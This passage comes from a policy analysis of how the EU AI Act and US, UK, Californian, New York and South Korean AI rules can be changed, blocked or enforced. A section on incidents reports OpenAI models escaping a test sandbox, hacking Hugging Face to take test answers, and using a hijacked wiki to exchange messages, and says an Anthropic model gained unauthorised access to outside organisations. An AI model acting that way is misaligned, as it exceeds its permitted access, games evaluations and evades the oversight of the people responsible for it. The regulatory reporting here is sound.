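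The strength of the Commission's reading depends on how the company uses the model. Suppose a bank trains a large model, never sells it, and uses it to decide which customers get loans. The model affects people's rights and is part of a service, so the recital clearly supports the Commission's reading. But a recital cannot override an article, and the bank could argue that "supply" has only one ordinary meaning.

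There is firmer support for applying the duties to testing before release, provided that the developer intends to release the model. The notification duty in Article 52 can apply before training starts. The Commission also dates a model's lifecycle from the start of the main pretraining run, so the duty to manage systemic risk would cover months of testing. But Article 3 defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so it is hard to say that a developer who cancels the release was ever a provider. Orrick noted that the Commission had promised to clarify the duties during development but gave no significant explanation in the guidelines.

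The hardest case is a model that a developer keeps for its own research, which is also the case that most worries Stix and colleagues. The Commission could argue that such a model is essential to the company's products if it writes much of their code or designs the next model, and this argument grows stronger as developers hand over more of their work to AI. The company would answer that this use is research and development, which the definition excludes before release. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually be read to include internal use. That finding helps little here because the duties on general-purpose models depend on placing them on the market.

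The company's argument is probably stronger, since the Commission would need a recital to prevail over two definitions in the Act. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents, but those requests do not settle whether the Act covers an unreleased model. The Commission could not resolve the doubt by delegated act either, because Article 97 gives it no power to amend the definitions in Article 3. The Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to cover research models with certainty.

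## Equivalent instruments in the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea

In the EU, only the Parliament and the Council can change the AI Act's definitions, while the Commission can change the compute threshold. Other governments divide these powers differently. California's legislature kept the power to change the state's compute threshold. South Korea's president sets that country's threshold by decree, and a British minister can now amend much of the UK's online safety statute if Parliament approves. The US federal government has relied on executive orders and agency rules, and has dropped two prominent ones since January 2025.

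### How US agencies make rules

Federal agencies make most binding rules by "notice and comment". The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's gazette, and accepts comments, often for 30 to 60 days. It then publishes a final rule that responds to the main objections. A court can strike down a rule that the agency has not adequately explained. The agency must normally follow the same steps to repeal a rule, so the procedure slows repeals as well as new rules.

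Agencies can also act more quickly through interim final rules and guidance. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency collects comments. An agency usually needs a good reason to issue one, but Congress exempted export controls from the comment requirement in 2018. Guidance explains how an agency interprets the law. Like the Commission's guidelines, it does not bind companies, and the agency can usually issue it without consulting anyone.

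### The 2023 reporting threshold

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, created the first American compute threshold for AI models. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about their safety tests and how they protected the model's weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industry and national defence, so Congress did not vote on either number.

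Both numbers were provisional, because the order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, after consulting other senior officials. This power resembled the Commission's power over the EU threshold, except that neither house of Congress could veto a change. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and kept the 10^26 figure. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The threshold had then been in force for less than 15 months, and the department had not changed it.

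### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, as an interim final rule. Exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips or the weights of the most advanced models abroad. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before its official publication, and companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office.

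On 13 May, two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. It called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised a replacement. In practice this ended the rule after four months, but the text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations because an agency cannot repeal a regulation by press release.

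The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking transactions against a rule that nobody was enforcing. The government has five years to pursue breaches of export law, so an exporter that relied on the press release had no firm guarantee against later enforcement.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the department should have sent its announcement to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must submit each new rule to both houses before it takes effect, and Congress then has 60 days to reject it by a special procedure. The department argued that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion while it prepared a formal repeal. On 12 May 2026, GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not yet a rule but found that the decision not to enforce was a rule, because it applied to every exporter and the department had not tied it to any process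 that might still change it.

The finding came a year after the press release and had little practical effect. Congress can reject a rule only if the president signs the resolution or two-thirds of each house override his veto, and a president has little reason to sign a resolution against his own administration's policy. Under the AI Act, by contrast, either the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act on its own.

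The formal repeal did not come until 18 months after the press release. The department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, sent a rule for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The agency rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 through another interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in which it confirmed that it had never enforced the old one.

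Even then, the repeal was incomplete. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the agency removed some provisions, including the control on model weights, but kept others, such as a licence exception for chip manufacturing.

The November rule also requires exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The agency set this new threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much computation the chips can do. The threshold took effect on publication, while the comment period runs until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster noted that the industry had not expected some of the changes.

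The agency could therefore delete one set of controls and impose another on the same day, before any outsider had commented. The Commission cannot change rules that quickly by delegated act. However, companies cannot count on such rules lasting. Both the executive order and the AI Diffusion Rule were dropped after a change of president. The AI Diffusion Rule's licensing system had never operated, so the decision to drop the rule could not have been based on experience with it.

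### California and New York

California set its compute threshold by statute. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators removed this power as one of several changes meant to address opposition. Instead, the Department of Technology must report to the legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions. The legislature need not act on its recommendations. If the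 department recommended raising the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27, it would stay at 10^26 until a new statute changed it.

The law constrains even the department's advice. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the criteria the department must consider: developers should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. These criteria favour a compute threshold over benchmark scores. The department must also follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. The 2023 executive order might have supplied one if it had stayed in force.

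The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, seven months before its first report was due. Epoch AI's projections suggest that the legislature will soon face the same question as the Commission.

California delegated a narrower power to its Office of Emergency Services, which may adopt regulations designating federal laws or guidance that meet conditions in the Act. The office can use this power to recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but not to decide which models the law covers.

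New York uses the same 10^26 figure but gives its regulator more discretion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended law gives the state's Department of Financial Services "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority". According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office within the department will make the rules, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk says the office can also approve federal rules as an alternative standard for reporting incidents, much as in California.

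Broad authority of this kind normally lets an agency fill in details, such as the form of an incident report, but an agency normally needs an express power to replace a number that legislators wrote into the statute. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a health council's restrictions on indoor smoking because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. The safest way to change New York's threshold is therefore to pass another statute.

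Amending a statute need not be slow. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), a senator introduced the amendments on 8 January 2026, the Senate passed them by 58 votes to 1 on 28 January, and Governor Hochul signed them on 27 March. The process took 78 days, compared with the 119 days (17 weeks) an EU delegated act needs when nobody objects or asks for more time.

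The comparison makes New York's process look better than it was, because the main bargaining took place before the legislature voted. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise. As in EU trilogues, a few elected politicians settled the text in private before the legislature approved it.

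### Henry VIII powers and AI chatbots in the United Kingdom

British statutes often give ministers powers to amend an Act of Parliament by regulation, known as Henry VIII powers. In 2026, the government obtained such a power for AI services.

It wanted the power because the Online Safety Act 2023 does not cover some AI chatbots. Woodhouse's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the Act covers search engines and services on which users share content, such as social media. A post containing AI-generated images therefore falls under the same rules as any other post. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Act. Under the criteria in its *AI chatbots and online regulation*, the Act does not cover a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and cannot generate pornography. When people used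 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to create sexualised images of women and children, Ofcom acknowledged that it lacked the power to deal with the scandal.

The government responded by adding a clause to a policing bill that was already before Parliament. It became section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which inserts a new section 216A into the Online Safety Act. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains what the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, can do by regulation:

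- bring generative AI services under the Act, with exemptions or thresholds
- give them duties like those that search engines and social media already have on illegal content
- give Ofcom matching powers, including the power to write a code of practice for chatbots

The minister may use the power only to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI to commit certain serious offences. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations in draft, and can debate but not amend them. The House of Commons very rarely rejects draft regulations.

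In the memorandum, the government argued that it did not yet have the evidence to write detailed duties into the bill and wanted to act once it had that evidence "rather than waiting for another suitable bill". *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) collected the objections. Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network, compared the combined changes in the policing bill and a separate children's bill to adding a third of the Online Safety Act. Owen Bennett, formerly of Ofcom, feared that the Act would lose public trust if the minister of the day could rewrite it. Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist, replied that the powers were not "a blank cheque" because they were tied to specific harms.

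Martellozzo is right about the purpose of the power, but its content is still very wide because the minister decides which services to cover and what they must do. In the EU, such a power could be challenged under the essential-elements rule. British courts have no equivalent rule. They can quash regulations that exceed the power Parliament granted, but they cannot strike down an Act for granting too broad a power.

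Woods also pointed out that using whichever bill is available limits what the power can cover. A power in a policing bill has to concern crime, so it cannot deal with chatbots that encourage addiction or harm users' mental health by lawful means. She called the result "a partial solution".

One speaker in the House of Lords asked for stronger scrutiny through the "super-affirmative" procedure, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). Under this procedure, the minister first publishes a proposal and must consider parliamentary committees' comments on it before asking for a vote. This would have given Parliament some influence over the wording but caused delay. The government kept the ordinary vote on a finished draft.

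The new power has not produced quick results. On 22 October 2026, more than seven months after the memorandum, Ofcom declined to recommend adding chatbot content to the Act's list of material harmful to children. Its reason was that new legislation might deal with such content, according to Reed Smith's running timeline, *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026) had described regulations as unlikely before 2027.

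Parliament required the minister to report by 31 December 2026 on the government's progress on the chatbot regulations. For a related power to restrict children's access to online services, it set deadlines for the regulations themselves. The minister must publish a timetable within three months of the statute's passage and lay the first regulations within a year after that. A minister who misses the second deadline must explain why and has six more months. The AI Act contains nothing similar for the compute threshold.

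### Ofcom's codes of practice

Ofcom's codes are closer to the EU's codes of practice, but they have more legal force. A service that takes the measures in a code counts as complying with the duties those measures cover. It may choose other measures, but must then show that they meet those duties.

Parliament can also block changes to a code. Ofcom consults on a draft and submits it to the Secretary of State, who can order changes for a few reasons, such as national security. The draft then goes to Parliament, where either House has 40 days to reject it, according to the preamble to Ofcom's *Draft amendments to the Protection of Children Code of Practice* (2026). Long recesses do not count towards the 40 days. If neither House rejects the draft, Ofcom issues the code, which takes effect 21 days later. The Secretary of State can agree to let Ofcom skip these steps for minor amendments.

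The stages after consultation took 138 days for a recent amendment on intimate images. The amendment recommends that certain services use "hash matching", which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known illegal images, including deepfakes. Ofcom submitted the text on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications published draft amended Illegal Content Codes of Practice* (2026). It issued the amended codes on 9 September, and they took effect on 30 September.

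The codes can therefore cover AI-generated images that circulate on social media, but not a standalone chatbot that produces them. The minister must use section 216A before the codes can cover such a chatbot.

### South Korea's presidential decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of AI systems above a certain amount of training compute to identify, assess and reduce the risks, but leaves the executive to set that amount by presidential decree. The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

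The decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. Besides compute, the US International Trade Administration lists the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights as criteria.

The Ministry of Science and ICT, which drafted the decree, cited the American 10^26 standard as one of its reasons for adopting the same number in South Korean law. An American president had introduced the standard by executive order, without a vote in Congress. Trump had revoked that order by the time the ministry cited the standard, although California had put the same figure into law.

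The procedure is short, taking 70 days from the start of consultation to signature. The ministry held a 40-day public consultation on the draft from 12 November to 22 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026). Two days later, the ministry said it would keep the draft largely unchanged. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry had rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement and a temporary halt to fines. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, one day before it took effect.

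In South Korea, a presidential decree goes through legal review and the cabinet before the president signs it, but it doesn't need a vote in the National Assembly. The Assembly can examine decrees and complain that one goes beyond the statute, but it would have to amend the Act to overturn a number set by decree. Courts can also refuse to apply a decree that conflicts with the statute.

On 21 May 2026 the government proposed amendments to the decree that were due to take effect on 21 July, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a Korean-language client note. The topics included public procurement and people who have difficulty using AI. The amendments also put into effect changes to the Act that the Assembly had passed on 30 December 2025, before the original Act had started to apply.

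### Who can change, block and reverse a rule

The table compares the main powers. The EU threshold is included for reference.

| Rule | Who can change it | Who can block a change | How a government can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | The Commission | The Parliament or the Council, each acting alone | A new delegated act, with the same objection period |
| US reporting threshold of 2023 | The Secretary of Commerce, until January 2025 | Congress, but only by passing a statute | The president revoked the whole order in one day |
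| US export controls on AI | The Commerce Department | Both houses of Congress, with the president's signature or a veto override | A press release ended enforcement, and formal repeal took 18 more months |
| California and New York thresholds | The state legislature | Either house, or the governor unless the houses override a veto | A new statute |
| UK rules for AI chatbots under section 216A | The Secretary of State | Either House of Parliament | New regulations, with the same two votes |
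| Ofcom's codes | Ofcom | Either House, within 40 days | A new amendment, usually by the same procedure |
| South Korean compute threshold | The president, on the ministry's proposal | The National Assembly, but only by amending the Act | A new decree, in about ten weeks if the first is a guide |

Rules that one office can make alone are also the easiest to undo. This can be an advantage, since a government that sets a bad threshold should be able to correct it quickly. But companies have less reason to spend money complying with a rule that may not survive the next election, and the public has less reason to rely on its protection.

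How easily a government can abandon a rule depends on whether the executive controls only the threshold or the duty as well. Biden's order created both the duty to report and the threshold, so both disappeared when Trump revoked it. A South Korean president can change the threshold within weeks, but the duty to manage risks is in the Act and would survive. The same is true of the EU's systemic-risk duties. This arrangement lets officials update the part most likely to go out of date while making the rest harder to abandon. A government can still make a duty ineffective by setting the threshold so high that no model reaches it, or by declining to enforce it, as the Commerce Department did.

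## How much time the faster routes have saved

Of the EU's secondary instruments, only guidelines have clearly been faster than legislation so far. Drafting the general-purpose AI code took a month longer than the Parliament and the Council took to pass the Digital Omnibus on AI, a full statute. The first harmonised standard took longer than the AI Act.

The table counts calendar days. The two figures for delegated acts are estimates based on the procedure.

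| Text | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | Entry into force, 1 August 2024 | 1,198 |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | Proposal, 19 November 2025 | Entry into force, 27 July 2026 | 250 |
| General-purpose AI code | Opening plenary, 30 September 2024 | Final text, 10 July 2025 | 283 |
| Guidelines on general-purpose models | Working paper, 22 April 2025 | Approval, 18 July 2025 | 87 |
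| Guidelines on transparency | Draft, 7 May 2026 | Final text, 20 July 2026 | 74 |
| First harmonised standard, EN 18286 | Commission's request, 22 May 2023 | Reference in the Official Journal, 14 October 2026 | 1,241 |
| Delegated act that both institutions clear early | Draft for comment | End of scrutiny | About 63 |
| Delegated act with no objection or extension | Draft for comment | End of scrutiny | 119 |
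| Update of the compute threshold | Planned briefing of the AI Board, 18 September 2025 | No public sign of a delegated act by 5 December 2026 | 443 so far |

A delegated act could lawfully take less than 63 days, since the law does not require the four-week comment period.

### Why the durations are hard to compare

The AI Act took almost five times as long as the Omnibus, although both went through the same legislative procedure. The time a text takes therefore depends only partly on the procedure. It also depends on how much the institutions have to settle in the text and how eager they are to finish it.

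The Omnibus had two advantages. It was a political priority, part of a wider digital law package that the Commission published on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It also had a hard deadline, because the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026 without an agreement. The regulation entered into force six days earlier.

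Much of the Omnibus was also easier to write than the code. Postponing a duty requires a new date, whereas the code's drafters had to decide how a company should assess the risk of losing control of a model. But the Omnibus did contain some new law. The European Parliament and Council added a prohibition and gave the AI Office detailed powers over certain AI systems, including powers to inspect business premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover.

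The code had an advantage because it filled in duties that the Parliament and the Council had already enacted. It took 283 days, on top of the 1,198 days that the statute took. The time saved is the extra time the legislators would have needed to negotiate the code's twelve commitments themselves, which nobody can measure.

The starting dates also leave out earlier work. The Commission was already asking for evidence for the Omnibus in early autumn 2025, and it invited participants for the code in the summer of 2024. The code took 343 days, counted from the day the AI Act entered into force.

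The figures are also limited because most describe first versions, while the usual argument for secondary instruments is that officials can revise them quickly. There is little evidence so far on the speed of revisions. By 5 December 2026, the code had gone 513 days without a change to its text, and the Parliament and the Council had amended the statute in that time.

### From finished text to enforcement

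A text can be ready long before anyone can enforce the duties it covers. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine a provider for breaching them until 2 August 2026. That was 388 days after the final code was published and two years after the Act entered into force.

On that date the Commission also gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order companies to reduce risks (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

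The Parliament and the Council had written these dates into the statute, so faster drafting could not bring them forward. If the chairs had finished the code in May 2025 as planned, companies would have had about ten more weeks to prepare, but the earliest date for a fine would have been the same. Writing codes and guidelines faster mostly benefits the companies that have to comply. It protects the public sooner only if a duty cannot take effect until the text is finished.

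### The ban on sexualised deepfakes

The nudification ban tested how fast the EU could respond to a problem that required a statute. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X used Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to produce sexualised images of women and children. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus a few weeks earlier, without a ban on nudification.

The Commission could act against X under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. But none of its powers under the AI Act let it ban the tools themselves, so the Parliament and the Council added the ban to the Omnibus.

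| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 to early January 2026 | The Grok images cause a public scandal |
| 26 January 2026 | The Commission opens an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act |
| March 2026 | The Council and the Parliament each include a ban in their negotiating positions |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement |
| 16 June 2026 | The Parliament adopts the text |
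| 29 June 2026 | The Council adopts it |
| 8 July 2026 | The two institutions sign the regulation |
| 24 July 2026 | The Official Journal publishes it |
| 27 July 2026 | The regulation enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban applies |

The ban became law about seven months after the scandal and applied after about eleven. This is close to a best case, because legislators could use a bill that was already in progress and had to pass by August. A separate proposal would have started later and without that deadline.

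The ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual or intimate imagery of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. A provider breaks the ban if it markets a system for making such material, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent it. The developer of a general image generator can therefore be liable even if it never intended the system for this use. An organisation that uses a system breaks the ban only if it does so to make the material.

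The new statute still leaves detail for later. Its preamble lists possible safeguards, such as training a model to refuse requests and filtering its output, and ties their adequacy to the state of the art. A provider has to judge which combination is enough until the Commission or a court decides.

A delegated power to amend the list of prohibitions would have saved some time, but perhaps not much. If the Commission had published a draft on 1 January 2026 and nobody had objected, scrutiny would have ended on 30 April, 88 days before the Omnibus entered into force. This doesn't count the time needed to write the draft. To save at most three months, the Parliament and the Council would have given up their control over what the EU bans outright.

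### The break-in at Hugging Face

The AI Act already had rules on systemic risk when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so this case shows how the Commission responds when it has duties to enforce and texts it can update.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the break-in had happened during an internal test of its models' hacking skills. The company had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks and switched off some of its usual safeguards. The models were supposed to have no direct access to the internet. They found an unknown flaw in software that connected the test environment to outside sources, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face's servers to take the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

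Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, writes that OpenAI reported the incident to both the AI Office and the public. The Commission could not yet fine model providers. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained that Europe had met the incident with "silence".

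The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, 34 days after OpenAI's disclosure, by sending out requests for information. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests dealt with cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer further questions about their duties under Article 55. The requests were a general check on the industry, made more urgent by the recent incidents. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser.

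More incidents came to light in September. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki for two months and used it to exchange messages, leaving about 18,000 posts. The company then filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

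By 9 October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews.

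The Commission sent further questions in November, as Business AM's *Europese Commissie vraagt Anthropic en OpenAI om uitleg over veiligheidsproblemen* (2026) reported on the 10th. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could begin that month.

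As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had revised a code or guideline, or adopted a delegated act, because of the incident. The Omnibus could not have addressed it either, because the Parliament and the Council had signed that text on 8 July.

The Commission had some reason to start by asking questions. It needed to know what had happened before deciding which rule had failed. The duty to manage systemic risk already covers cyberattacks and loss of control, and new rules could not have applied to past events.

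But the incidents exposed gaps that guidance could help close. It is unclear how serious an incident must be to trigger the duty to report "serious incidents". The code sets deadlines for particular kinds of harm, but The Next Web pointed out that the wiki takeover caused no measurable harm, so no deadline clearly applied. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also noted a dispute over whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Herbosch argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One reason for doubt is that OpenAI had never intended to release one of the models involved.

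The Commission could have addressed the first of these gaps quickly. It had already published a reporting template and guidance for such incidents in November 2025. If it had started revising them on the day of OpenAI's disclosure and worked as fast as it did on its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, it would have finished on 16 October. A delegated act would not have helped, because the Commission cannot use one to change the reporting duty or the Act's definitions. The emergency procedure that the chairs of the safety chapter had proposed for the code might have suited this case, but the Commission never set one up.

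### How late standards delayed the statute

Late secondary instruments can also delay the law they are meant to support. The AI Act's high-risk duties are broad, and companies were counting on standards and guidelines to learn what would be enough to comply. When these texts did not arrive on time, the legislators postponed the duties.

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025. They missed that date. Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* that in autumn 2025 the two bodies announced exceptional measures to speed up the work. The first standard, on quality management, gained legal effect 73 days after the high-risk duties were originally due to start.

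The Commission was late too. The Act required it to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by 2 February 2026. It was still collecting comments on a draft until 23 June, 141 days after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. A company unsure whether its hiring software was high-risk would have had at most 40 days to find out and comply before the duties were due to apply.

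If standards are missing, the Act allows the Commission to write common specifications by implementing act. But in the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council listed common specifications among the things that were late, along with standards, guidance and national authorities. National governments were responsible for the national authorities, so the secondary instruments were only part of the problem.

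The Omnibus postponed the duties by 16 months for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and education, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. The effect will last longer for some systems, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A firm that starts selling CV-sorting software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version without meeting the requirements, whereas under the original date it would have had to comply from the first sale. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

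The legislators tried to prevent a repeat by setting new deadlines. By 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties begin, the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale. Its guidelines on combining the Act with product-safety laws are due by 1 August 2027, a year before the duties for products covered by those laws begin. If the Commission misses these dates, the duties will still start on schedule unless the Parliament and the Council amend the Act again.

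### Staffing, consultation, pressure and political will

The AI Office is small for its workload. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that it had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Other counts of the safety staff are similar. Stan reported 36, and Pisonero Hernández wrote in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had told the Parliament there were more than 40.

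The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to AI safety, the total would be 76, short of the 100 that the chairs of the safety chapter wanted. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reported that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus requires adequate resources for the AI Office but also gives it more to do, including supervising many AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model.

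Staff shortages probably slowed the high-risk guidelines and make frequent updates of the code less likely, because the office that writes these texts also has to enforce the Act. Staff shortages are a weaker explanation for the unchanged compute threshold, because the Commission had outside studies on it by October 2025 and could update it by changing as little as a single number.

Consultation took less time than people often assume. The comment periods took up 60 of the 283 days for the general-purpose code, across three rounds, and 30 of the 87 days for the guidelines on general-purpose models. These figures leave out the time spent reading replies. Halving the comment periods would have saved 30 days on the code and 15 on the guidelines.

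Industry pressure is harder to measure. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. The legislators postponed the high-risk duties, which lacked standards, but kept the dates for general-purpose models, which already had a code and guidelines. This suggests that lobbying for delay works best when companies can plausibly say that nobody has told them how to comply, which they can't say if the regulator finishes its guidance on time.

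The Commission also faced pressure from President Trump, who accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different digital law. A few weeks later, the Commission still went ahead with the first stage of enforcement by sending its requests to American AI developers. Fining them would be a harder test of its willingness to enforce the rules under US pressure. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape how the rules are enforced for years.

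Political will explains the differences in speed better than the other causes. The Parliament and the Council passed a statute in 250 days when missing the deadline would have meant that the high-risk duties took effect before companies had the standards. The Commission finished its guidelines on general-purpose models 15 days before the corresponding duties began, and its transparency guidelines 13 days before. The compute threshold has no such deadline, and by keeping the old number the Commission avoids a dispute with either the governments that want fewer models covered or the experts who worry about what a higher threshold would miss. The standards and the high-risk guidelines were late despite their deadlines, but a deadline makes a delay visible and forces someone to deal with it.

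## Who shaped the code of practice

Model providers had more direct access to the drafters of the general-purpose AI code than any other group, and several changes between drafts matched their requests. It is much harder to show that their access caused those changes. Providers also complained that the code went too far, and some provisions they disliked remained.

### Who could take part and who could speak

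In July 2024 a group of members of the European Parliament asked the AI Office to involve civil society, academics and companies in drafting the code, according to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024). The group included Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the AI Act. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals applied to take part, the European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest for participation in drafting* (2024) reported.

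The European AI Office's *Call for expression of interest to participate in the drawing-up* (2024) set different conditions for each group. Companies needed existing or planned operations in the EU, and selling a model there was enough for a developer. Civil society and rightsholders' organisations needed a physical presence in the EU and had to represent the people the code would affect. An American developer could therefore qualify more easily than an American campaign group. Academics took part as individuals and needed relevant expertise but no link to the EU. The AI Office encouraged individual authors to work through an organisation that represented them.

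The meetings took place online, and few participants could speak. For the first draft, the AI Office planned to invite a "balanced set" of interested participants to speak, according to the announcement reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. Everyone else could answer polls and submit questions.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, interviewed participants for an investigation published in April 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that participants submitted questions in advance and voted on one another's, and that the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. The deadline for requesting a speaking slot sometimes passed before the document under discussion was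 published.

All participants could also comment on each draft in writing, over about two to four weeks. In its *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), the AI Office warned that it would discard replies from anyone who was not an eligible participant. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues report in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the chairs received 336 submissions on the second draft, slightly fewer than on the first.

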